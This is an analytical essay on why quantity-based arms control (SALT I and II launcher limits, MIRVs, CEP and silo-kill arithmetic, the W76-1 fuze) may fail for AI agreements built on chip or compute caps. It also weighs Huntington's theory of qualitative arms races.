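# Quantitative limits and qualitative advantage in arms control and AI agreements

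## The argument and the terms it uses

Arms control agreements limit weapons by number, by quality, or by both. A quantitative limit caps how many of something a state may have, such as missile launchers in Cold War nuclear treaties or computer chips in several recent proposals for AI agreements. A qualitative limit restricts what those things can do, or the testing and research that would improve them. Numbers are usually easier to check. For example, satellite photographs can show how many missile silos a state has, but not how accurate the missiles inside are.

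That convenience had a drawback in the first American and Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear arms, the Interim Agreement produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972. The agreement froze the two sides' launcher numbers. Article I, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), committed both states not to start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. Article IV let them modernize and replace the missiles and launchers they already had. The negotiators agreed that silos would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, but they set no limit on warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this left each side free to enlarge its force by putting several warheads on each missile. Both did so, and by January 1978 the United States had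 550 missiles with three warheads apiece and the Soviet Union was deploying types that carried four, six and eight, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978).

An agreement on AI might go the same way. Suppose two states cap their stocks of AI chips, or the amount of computation used to train each new model, and both fully comply. Their researchers keep finding ways to build better models with the same computing power. After some years, both states are still within the caps, but their AI systems can do things that nobody had in mind when the states signed the agreement.

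*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear record for guidance on AI, along with objections to the comparison. The objections are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed with heavy involvement from non-state actors. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it is worth knowing why a policy that worked for missiles would fail for AI. The warning from SALT is slightly different, because it concerns a policy that had trouble even with missiles.

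### Launchers, warheads and the means of checking

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds a missile and fires it. The missile is the rocket, and the warhead is the part of its load containing the explosive. A warhead travels inside a reentry vehicle, a casing built to survive the return through the atmosphere. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries two or more, each of which can strike a different target. Circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy. It is the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads fall, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate weapon.

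Small changes in CEP mattered a great deal because silos are hardened to survive anything except a near hit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Soviet missiles accurate to between 1,200 and 1,500 feet could probably destroy no more than about 40 to 60 percent of America's land-based missiles. With accuracy of about 600 feet and two warheads aimed at each silo, the estimate rose above 90 percent, a difference that a count of launchers would not have shown.

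Distinguishing MIRVs from accuracy is useful for the AI comparison, although both are called "qualitative" improvements. Putting six warheads on a missile that used to carry one is a change in number. The 1972 agreement missed it because the negotiators had counted launchers, but a later treaty could in principle count warheads. A treaty could not limit accuracy in the same way, because accuracy does not come in units that can be added up.

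An agreement's unit of account is the thing it counts as a stand-in for the power it is trying to restrain. In *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress on the verification of a later round of nuclear talks, Lowenthal (1982) attributed the choice to count launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly to what each side could see. Lowenthal explained that once a missile is in its silo, only a physical inspection can establish how many reentry vehicles it carries, and neither government was likely to welcome foreign inspectors at its silos. SALT II, the successor treaty of 1979, went somewhat beyond counting. Its first article, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), committed the parties to limit arms "quantitatively and qualitatively", and the treaty treated every missile of a type that had flown with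 MIRVs as a MIRVed missile, whatever it carried.

Lowenthal also distinguished monitoring from verification, terms that people often use interchangeably. Monitoring means collecting data about what the other side is doing. In verification, officials then assess the data and decide how much an activity matters and what response it calls for. A state can monitor well and verify badly, for instance if its satellites photograph a new structure but its officials cannot agree on what it is for.

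All monitoring under the 1972 SALT I agreements was done from a distance. The negotiators had intensively researched ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to the State Department account in the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. These methods relied on a state's own satellites, radars and signal interception, which diplomats call national technical means. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) identifies imaging from space as the main method. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal anything from them. AI proposals now use the term too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses it for satellite, aerial,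 cyber and signals collection, including thermal imagery.

### Weights, compute and copies

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight, and the weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input. The US government defines weights in much the same way in NTIA's *Glossary*. During training, developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting weights are stored as a file of numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

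Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can perform per second. Both units appear in proposals for agreements, where a cap in FLOP restricts the size of a job and a cap in FLOP/s restricts the machinery that could do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements through hardware, defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and allows for either measure.

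Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. The same chips can handle both training and inference because the arithmetic is so similar. To answer a question, a chip multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer. To train, it performs the same multiplications and then works out how each weight should change. Both tasks consist of vast numbers of simple operations that can run in parallel, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the GPU as a chip for both training and running models. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) observes that, in practice, the industry serves its users on the same classes of high-end chip that it bought for training.

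An inspector who has counted every chip in a building still does not know whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The draft superintelligence treaty has a separate term, chip-use verification, for methods that would distinguish permitted activities on a chip from prohibited ones.

A model copy is one running instance of a trained model. The model's weights are easy to duplicate, so the number of copies a state can run depends on its chips. A thousand copies can work on a thousand problems at once, but they all have the same abilities because they share the same weights. Model quality refers to which problems a copy can solve, how reliably it solves them, and how long it can work without help.

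A model's quality can depend on the quantity of computation it uses, though. A model may do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation to generate a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or to make many attempts. The International AI Safety Report found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth as much, if the model can sample repeatedly or reason at greater length. A developer could therefore stay well under a cap on training and use inference compute to make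 up for the missing ability. The same paper notes that existing legal thresholds place no obligations on inference compute.

### The four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that countable limits will fail for AI runs as follows.

1. An agreement can reliably limit only what the parties can count or observe.
2. Advantage in AI lies mainly in the quality of models, and much less in the number of units a state has.
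3. Model quality can rise within any countable limit, far enough and fast enough to give one party a decisive advantage.
4. Verifying counts, however well, is therefore not enough. The standard of verification must be stricter, or it must be aimed at something else.

A decisive advantage here means a lead that lets its holder impose its will on a rival before the rival can catch up or respond, which is a much stronger condition than merely being ahead.

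People dispute every step. The first premise looks safest, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a version of the case for it. Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently against objective standards. AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance, and methods for reading a network's inner workings are not yet mature enough to yield evidence that all experts would accept. But "observe" covers more than "count". The other side could observe a missile's qualities by watching flight tests, and tests also reveal a model's abilities. One possible rule that Baker (2023) gives as an example in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would be a qualitative limit, since it would require training to stop once a large model reaches a set level of offensive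 cyber ability on an objective benchmark. However, developers can run such tests indoors, with nobody watching. Counting is difficult too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because secret data centres appear so hard to find.

Model copies are the main difficulty for premise 2. If a state with ten times the chips can run ten times as many equally able copies on weapons research or network intrusion, then part of its advantage is quantitative, and a treaty can limit that part to some extent. The size of that part is an empirical question. The tradeoff between training and inference is a further difficulty, because it lets a countable input improve quality directly.

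The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is too broad as worded. It cannot hold for *any* limit, since a state with no chips can't train anything. The premise should be judged by how much improvement remains possible, and how quickly, under a limit that governments might accept. That depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of known algorithmic advances could have been developed under various compute caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, though caps at some levels may slow it. Even rapid progress would not prove that the resulting advantage is decisive. The Congressional Budget Office projected the loss of over 90 percent of America's land-based missiles,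 but added that bombers and submarines would still allow devastating retaliation.

The last step is a conclusion that combines two different worries. One is that a party obeys the agreement and pulls ahead anyway. Better verification doesn't prevent this, because there is no violation to find. The parties have to change the limit or extend it to cover something new. Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying rules on AI chips and thinks preparation could reduce the difficulties to levels states have managed before, but still wants compute thresholds to change as algorithms improve.

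The other worry is cheating, which stricter verification does help address. Arms controllers have usually asked only for adequate verification, meaning it can reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it misses smaller ones. What counts as significant can change. Lowenthal noted that as nuclear forces shrink, fewer hidden weapons are enough for breakout, a secret or sudden departure from an agreement that gains an advantage before the others can respond. Better algorithms could similarly reduce the number of hidden chips needed, since a stock too small to matter in one year might train a dangerous model a few years later.

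## What SALT counted and what it left free

The Interim Agreement of 1972 set different ceilings for the two sides. The United States could keep its existing 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 tubes on 62. The United States started with 656 tubes and the Soviet Union with 740. Each side could exceed its starting level only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The agreement did not limit the number of bombers.

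Congress objected to the agreement's unequal numbers, and in September 1972 it asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The agreement ran for five years. Shortly before it expired in October 1977, both governments announced they would keep to it while negotiating a successor.

SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings for the two sides. Lowenthal lists them as 2,250 launchers in total, this time including heavy bombers. Within that total, each side could have 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be for ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine tubes in December 1979, so it would have had to give up about a hundred launchers even before counting its bombers.

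According to Kieninger's (2016) *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history drawn from American archives, the ceilings required less of the United States, which had stopped adding ICBMs in 1968. Norris and Cochran (1990), in *Making a Virtue of Necessity*, concluded that the negotiators of both agreements had set the launcher limits largely to fit weapons the two sides already planned to build.

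### Why the negotiators counted launchers

The first ballistic missiles carried one warhead each, so for much of the 1960s the number of launchers was close to the number of warheads. Launchers were also easy to see from space, and satellites could help confirm their removal because the work left large traces. Lowenthal described how crews stripped the cables out of a silo, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. On a submarine, they could cut out the section with the launch tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together.

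Missiles would have been harder to count than launchers. Surveillance could detect raw materials arriving at a factory or workers changing shifts, but it could not establish what the factory made unless someone saw the product come out. A government could therefore build spare missiles and hide them.

Warheads were even harder to count, because a missile looks the same in a satellite photograph however many it carries. The American Minuteman III, a land-based missile, had flown with as many as seven reentry vehicles but reportedly carried three in service. The submarine-launched Poseidon had flown with 14 and reportedly carried nine or ten. Lowenthal calculated that the 550 Minuteman IIIs and 320 Poseidons of 1982 carried between 4,530 and 4,850 warheads with their reported loads, but would have carried 8,330 with the largest loads they had flown.

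Accuracy was also difficult to judge from outside. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War to check what American intelligence had believed in the 1970s. The Americans knew fairly well how many missiles of each kind the Soviet Union had, but they had much more trouble judging the missiles' quality. They estimated that the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres.

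### Warheads under the ceilings

The Soviet Union had 2,358 missile launchers in 1972, counting 1,618 silos and its starting level of 740 submarine tubes, and 2,348 in December 1979. Over the same years its strategic warheads rose from 2,550 to 6,700, and a year later it had 7,488, according to estimates in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a set of Natural Resources Defense Council tables (Norris and Cochran 1997). Bombers do not explain the increase, since the Soviet Union had 157 throughout.

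The growth came from replacing old missiles with new ones, which the agreement allowed. For example, 150 SS-17s with four warheads each replaced SS-11s, most of which had carried one. Podvig found that the first version of the heavier SS-18, in service from 1974, usually carried eight warheads and had a CEP of about 700 metres. The second, from 1979, carried ten and had a CEP of about 370 metres. Its designers had barely changed the missile's frame and had worked mostly on guidance and the stage that releases the warheads.

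The United States had made the same kind of change earlier. Until August 1970, each of its 1,054 ICBMs carried a single warhead. By July 1975, it had deployed all 550 three-warhead Minuteman IIIs. With the 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titan IIs, which still carried one warhead each, that made 2,154 warheads in the same number of silos. The increase at sea was larger. The Navy eventually put Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each. At nine or ten warheads per missile, those 496 tubes held about 4,500 to 5,000 warheads.

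The Pentagon's published totals for the start of 1979, bombers included, were 9,200 American warheads and 5,000 Soviet ones. Norris and Cochran note that the Pentagon's figures for both countries are always lower than theirs. All warhead totals from this period are less certain than the launcher totals. For Soviet ICBMs in 1972, Kieninger gives 1,607 and the Arms Control Association 1,618, a difference of less than one percent. But in June 1972 Alexander Haig, the deputy national security adviser, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the Soviets had about 3,700 warheads, over a thousand more than Norris and Cochran's figure for the end of that year. Some of the gap may be due to definitions, since some missiles carried up to three warheads that their crews could not aim separately, and analysts could count those as three or as one.

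SALT II's separate limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs would have left room for thousands of warheads. According to Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union in 1984 had 278 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s carrying six and 140 SS-17s carrying four. These 778 missiles were within the limit and could deliver 5,500 warheads. Five years earlier, all Soviet ICBMs with multiple warheads could deliver a little over 3,000.

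The Interim Agreement did not necessarily cause the growth in warheads. President Johnson had authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first MIRVed Minutemen were on alert almost two years before the signing. The limit on launchers appears to have done some good. In December 1966 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, and the Soviet Union then built so quickly that the 1972 agreement set its ceiling at 1,618. After that, the number of launchers stopped rising. Norris and Cochran (1990) credit the SALT agreements with making the two forces more predictable, although the two sides together added over 13,000 warheads in the 18 years after SALT I.

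### How MIRVs escaped the agreement

The Johnson administration wanted MIRVs for two reasons. The Soviet Union was building defences against ballistic missiles around Moscow, and a missile that released several warheads would give those defences more targets. MIRVs were also a cheap way to increase firepower without building more missiles. Flight tests began in August 1968, and by June 1969, five months into Richard Nixon's presidency, the United States had conducted seven and planned 21 more over the following year.

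The timing of these tests mattered because a limit on MIRVs was much easier to check before the tests were complete than afterwards. American officials expected satellites and radar to detect MIRV flight tests. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could distinguish its MIRVed missiles from ordinary ones without inspecting them, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections. The United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970.

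Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American SALT delegation, wanted to stop the tests and freeze both sides' forces. He warned in 1969 that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon, who wanted to preserve the American lead in technology, would not let him propose this to the Soviet delegation. In a telephone call with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Nixon singled out MIRVs as the one issue on which not to give way. In April 1970 the two governments exchanged proposals for a MIRV ban, but neither could accept the other's terms. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspection so that the Soviet Union would refuse.

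By the time the leaders signed the Interim Agreement, the United States had MIRVs on land and at sea, while the Soviet Union would not deploy any until 1974. The White House saw this as a reason to accept fewer launchers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that Nixon had accepted the Soviet advantage in numbers because the United States had better technology and more long-range bombers. American warheads could strike within a quarter of a mile of a target, and the Pentagon believed that Soviet missiles could do no better than half a mile. The Soviet Union needed three of its huge SS-9 missiles to hit the targets that one Minuteman III could cover. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

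Smith's agency had already estimated how long that advantage might last. In 1969 it predicted that the Soviet Union could fit its large ICBMs with up to eight warheads each by 1978, and officials calculated that 400 such missiles could carry 3,200. That was close to the actual force, which Podvig puts at almost 500 MIRVed ICBMs with more than 3,000 warheads by 1978–79. Kissinger had changed his mind well before then. In March 1973, with Soviet flight tests about to begin, he told the head of the American delegation that if Soviet MIRVs were not limited, the United States would face "an unbelievable strategic problem".

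The limits of what inspectors or satellites can count do not fully explain why SALT failed. In 1969 a limit on MIRV testing looked feasible to monitor, but the American government did not want one. It preferred a treaty that counted launchers partly because such a treaty would not limit MIRVs. By the time the United States wanted to limit Soviet MIRVs, monitoring had become harder and the United States had little left to offer in exchange.

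Kissinger concluded in his own 1983 account, Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that "the age of MIRVS has doomed the SALT approach", and acknowledged that the Nixon administration had made Johnson's decision irrevocable. He gave three reasons for going ahead. During the Vietnam War the administration had only one funded offensive strategic weapons programme to answer the rapid Soviet build-up, and it was reluctant to give that up. It doubted that Soviet missiles could become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. And the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about discussing a MIRV ban.

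The archives support the first reason better than the third. Kieninger found that Nixon did not authorize Smith's delegation even to explore Soviet views on MIRVs in the opening round of talks in Helsinki. But the Soviet delegates did not raise MIRVs in that round either, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted Smith's freeze. The second reason was a technical judgment that later events made obsolete.

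Kissinger argued that MIRVs had ruined SALT because a rough balance in launchers no longer discouraged a surprise attack. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys. When each missile carries several warheads, the side that strikes first can destroy more missiles than it uses, even if both sides have the same number of missiles and the same number of warheads.

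### The arithmetic of missiles against silos

The chance that a single warhead destroys a silo depends on two distances. One is the CEP. The other is the lethal radius (LR), the distance within which the explosion is strong enough to destroy the silo. The standard formula is:

P = 1 − 0.5<sup>(LR/CEP)²</sup>

The formula follows from the definition of CEP. If warheads scatter around the aim point in a bell-curve pattern, equally in every direction, the chance that one lands farther away than a distance *r* is 0.5 raised to the power (*r*/CEP)². When *r* equals the CEP, the exponent is one and the chance is a half, as the definition requires. A warhead fails if it lands farther away than the lethal radius, so the probability of a kill is one minus the chance of landing beyond that radius.

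If a warhead's lethal radius equals its CEP, it has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker with 1,000 single-warhead missiles can aim one warhead at each of 1,000 silos and destroy about 500. With three warheads per missile, it can aim three at each silo. A silo then survives only if all three miss, which happens one time in eight, so the attacker destroys about 875.

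Suppose that engineers also halve the CEP. The ratio of LR to CEP becomes two and its square is four, so a single warhead misses one time in 16. All three warheads miss one time in 4,096, so on average fewer than one of the 1,000 silos survives.

Real missiles sometimes fail. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of arriving and exploding, its chance of destroying its silo in this last case falls from about 94 percent to 75 percent. Three warheads aimed at the same silo then all fail to destroy it one time in 64, so the attacker destroys about 984 silos. The table shows these results and the case in which accuracy improves but the number of warheads stays the same.

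| Warheads per missile | CEP | Silos destroyed if every warhead works | Silos destroyed at 80 percent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to LR | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | Equal to LR | 875 | 784 |
| 1 | Half of LR | 938 | 750 |
| 3 | Half of LR | Nearly all | 984 |

The attacker has 1,000 launchers in every row, so a treaty that counted launchers would treat all four forces as equal. A treaty that counted warheads would distinguish the first row from the second but not from the third. With perfect reliability, halving the CEP does as much as aiming four times as many warheads at each silo, because the formula squares the ratio. If warheads work only 80 percent of the time, one warhead per silo can't be expected to destroy more than 80 percent of the silos, however accurate it is, so tripling the number of warheads helps slightly more than halving the CEP.

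The figure of 984 also assumes that the three warheads aimed at each silo fail independently, which they may not if they travel on the same missile. If every failure were a failure of the missile itself, and each missile sent its whole load to a single silo, each failed launch would spare one silo, and about 200 silos would survive in total. An attacker would avoid this by spreading each missile's warheads over three silos.

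The same numbers support Kissinger's point about striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and each warhead has a 50 percent chance of a kill. An attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500. If each missile instead carries three warheads, each side has 3,000 warheads, and the attacker can send one to each silo by firing only a third of its missiles. It again destroys about 500 but keeps about 667.

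Halving the CEP is a realistic assumption, since the CEP of the Soviet SS-18 fell by nearly that much, from 700 to 370 metres, between its two versions. For a given lethal radius, one newer warhead was about as effective against a silo as 3.6 older ones. The newer missile also carried ten warheads instead of eight, so the silo-destroying power of each launcher rose by a factor of about 4.5. These are theoretical calculations, and they don't establish whether such gains would have decided anything in a crisis or a war.

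### A new fuze on an old warhead

A much later American programme improved the odds of destroying a silo without adding warheads or reducing the CEP. In 2009 the US Navy began to receive the W76-1, a refurbished version of the 100-kiloton W76 warhead for its submarine-launched Trident II missiles. The W76-1 has a different fuze, the device that determines when the warhead explodes. According to *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, this fuze roughly tripled the killing power of America's submarine missiles.

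The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height. A nuclear explosion can destroy a silo from anywhere inside a dome-shaped volume of air above it, but some warheads with the old fuze passed through the top of the dome and exploded on the ground too far beyond the silo to destroy it. The new fuze measures its altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres, before air resistance has slowed the warhead much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it is on course to overshoot, so the fuze sets it off at a height within the dome as it passes over the target. The Navy can get the most from this fuze by aiming slightly beyond the silo, so that more warheads overshoot than fall short.

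The threefold estimate comes from a calculation like the one above. For this warhead, used against the hardest Russian silos, the CEP and the lethal distance on the ground are both about 100 metres, so about half of the warheads would succeed with the old fuze. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 86 percent would succeed with the new one. Three warheads with the old fuze aimed at one silo would have nearly the same chance of destroying it, 87.5 percent. They estimate that the new fuze raises the chance of success from 83 to 99 percent against targets built to withstand a fifth as much blast pressure.

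They calculated that assigning two W76-1s to each of Russia's 136 silo-based missiles would use 272 of the roughly 506 then deployed. Limits on warheads or CEP would not have covered the change. A treaty would have needed a rule about fuzes, which someone would have had to think of in advance.

The US government denies that the warhead can do anything new. In 2010 it committed not to give its nuclear weapons new military capabilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which refurbished the warheads, maintained that the programme kept to that commitment. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasted this denial with the Pentagon's budget documents for 2016, which described the fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine missiles. A director of the Navy's missile programme had also written in 1997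 that a modified fuze would let the W76 threaten hardened targets.

The two positions are partly compatible. The United States gained more warheads that could destroy hardened silos, but it already had that ability with the W88, a larger Navy warhead that used the same kind of fuze. Kristensen (2017), in *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, put the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy such targets at about 20 percent a decade earlier and 100 percent by 2017.

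## Whether qualitative leads last, and what they decided in the nuclear case

The American lead in MIRVs lasted only a few years. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the United States first deployed MIRVed missiles on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978. Podvig dates the first Soviet deployment on land to 1974. If qualitative leads usually disappear this quickly, an agreement that doesn't limit quality may be less dangerous than the history of SALT suggests.

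Huntington (1958), an American political scientist, argued something close to this in *Arms Races*, before either side had MIRVs. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. The race is quantitative if they add more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative if they replace those weapons with new and more effective types. Most races involve some of both.

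Huntington thought that the side with more resources and determination wins a quantitative race, and that a state that has fallen well behind seldom recovers. But a new type of weapon makes both sides' existing stocks less valuable, so they start again nearly level. He wrote of qualitative superiority that "once achieved it is always lost," and compared the quantitative race to a marathon and the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes.

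He gave two reasons. The first was that rivals tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. Before the First World War, private firms sold new weapons to any interested government, so the great powers' armaments looked much alike. Governments later moved weapons research into secret laboratories, but separate teams working on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer. The second was that a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity. During those years the rival learns of the weapon and can start its own programme before the leader has enough to exploit its lead.

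Huntington cared about this mainly because he thought rough equality made war less likely. He also thought a qualitative race put less strain on the population, because new weapons replaced old ones instead of adding to them. For example, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. He therefore favoured agreements that limited numbers and pushed the competition into quality. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if it set off a race in aircraft and bases. Eleven years later, Gerard Smith warned against the same diversion of the arms race.

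### Warships and the atomic bomb

Huntington's most detailed cases are naval. For about a century before the 1840s, France kept its navy at roughly two-thirds of British strength. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, a steam warship with 92 guns and a screw propeller, which outclassed everything in the British fleet until Britain launched the *Agamemnon* two years later. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 it had as many steam ships of the line as Britain.

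Britain soon outbuilt France in steamships, but by then France had moved on to ironclads, warships protected by iron armour. France launched its first ironclad in November 1859, 13 months before Britain did. The Admiralty kept building wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it made the largest request for timber in its history. France matched or led Britain in ironclads until 1865.

| Type of ship | Year | Britain | Rival | British ships per rival ship |
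|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ships of the line | 1852 | 73 | France, 45 | 1.6 |
| Steam ships of the line | 1858 | 29 | France, 29 | 1.0 |
| Steam ships of the line, afloat | 1861 | 53 | France, 35 | 1.5 |
| Ironclads, built or building | 1861 | 7 | France, 15 | 0.5 |
| Ironclads | 1866 | 19 | France, 13 | 1.5 |
| Older battleships | 1908 | 63 | Germany, 26 | 2.4 |
| Dreadnoughts authorized | 1908 | 12 | Germany, 9 | 1.3 |

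These figures fit the claim that a lead in quality does not last, but they fit the claim about equality less well, because Britain twice restored the old ratio of about three to two by building more ships. A qualitative race keeps two unequal states level only if the next innovation arrives before the richer state has finished building. Huntington recognized this and expected the tendency toward equality to strengthen as innovation sped up.

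The Royal Navy's traditional policy was to let others innovate first and then build quickly. Admiral John Fisher reversed it in 1904 by proposing the Dreadnought, a battleship with only heavy guns that would make all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Many people in Britain thought this was like sinking much of the fleet. But American and German designers were moving in the same direction, and Huntington judged that Fisher was right to go first. Germany came closest in 1911, when it reached 64 percent of British strength. Huntington argued that if Germany had introduced a still better ship in 1909, Britain could never have established a clear lead in Dreadnoughts.

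The American monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, lasted longer than Huntington's theory would suggest. He explained that the United States had developed the bomb for an earlier conflict and carried that lead into its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Later gaps were shorter. The Soviet hydrogen bomb came ten months after the American one, and in 1957 the two countries were about level in developing long-range missiles.

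The monopoly is also evidence about how much a large lead can decide. The Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the start of the Soviet blockade of Berlin both happened in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A small group of Americans urged a preventive attack before the Soviet Union could build its own bombs, but the government never launched one.

MIRVs fit Huntington's theory only in part. The Soviet Union did catch up, as he would have expected. But slow production was also supposed to stop the leader from exploiting its lead, and the United States had already deployed its entire planned land-based force of MIRVed Minuteman missiles when the Soviet Union was only beginning to deploy MIRVs.

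### Tests and criticisms of the theory

Jennings (1974) tested Huntington's theory on the Cold War in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*. Jennings, an army colonel at the National War College in Washington, first defined two kinds of arms race numerically. A race was quantitative if armaments grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, with a matching increase on the other side, and qualitative if new forms of weapon replaced old ones about every five years.

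By these definitions the two countries ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953, and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. The competition in strategic nuclear weapons then became mainly qualitative, at least on the American side. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in offensive nuclear systems in 28 years, from the first atomic bombers to MIRVs.

Relations also became calmer as the competition became more qualitative. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973, and the two nuclear forces reached rough parity. Jennings concluded that the evidence gave Huntington "qualified support". The support was qualified because Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution, such as the need to keep forces on the Chinese border and each superpower's ability to destroy the other.

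Jennings found that the United States kept its lead in quality throughout the period, but the Soviet Union overtook it in the total number of missiles and long-range bombers in 1970. This suggests that parity came about partly because the Soviet Union used numbers to make up for lower quality, which is not how Huntington expected it to happen.

The result also depends on how one classifies MIRVs. Jennings treated them as mainly a qualitative step because they made single-warhead missiles obsolescent, but acknowledged that a quantitative race might still be going on if one counts warheads. The count of six changes is also debatable, because it comes from a list of six generations of weapons and is right only if the atomic bomb itself counts as the first change. Otherwise there were five changes, or one every 5.6 years, which narrowly misses the five-year standard.

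Some historical evidence suggests that quantitative races are more likely to end in war, but it is thin. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, the editors added a classification of his 13 arms races, drawing on the judgment of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. Of the 12 races that had ended, six were purely quantitative, and four of those ended in war. The other six had some qualitative element, though none was purely qualitative, and only one of them ended in war. But four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same one, the Second World War.

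Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, wrote in the same issue that Huntington had overlooked what a state might do with a temporary lead. The technologically weaker side could pull ahead for a while, and determined leaders might act before their rival caught up. The French writer Raymond Aron, whom Jennings cites, also saw the qualitative competition as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers.

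Huntington's essay gives some support to this objection. He found that war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other, and a rapid qualitative race could produce many such moments. He also quoted a British historian who thought that France's brief supremacy in ironclads might have been epoch-making if France and Britain had gone to war. Little better evidence appeared in the years that followed, and Gray (1974) complained that arms control specialists had still not examined arms races systematically.

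### Submarines and the safety of retaliation

A nuclear lead would be decisive if its holder could destroy so many of the rival's weapons that it had little to fear from retaliation. Critics feared that MIRVs would make this possible. As early as 1962, scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, warned that MIRVs would let each attacking missile destroy more enemy missiles.

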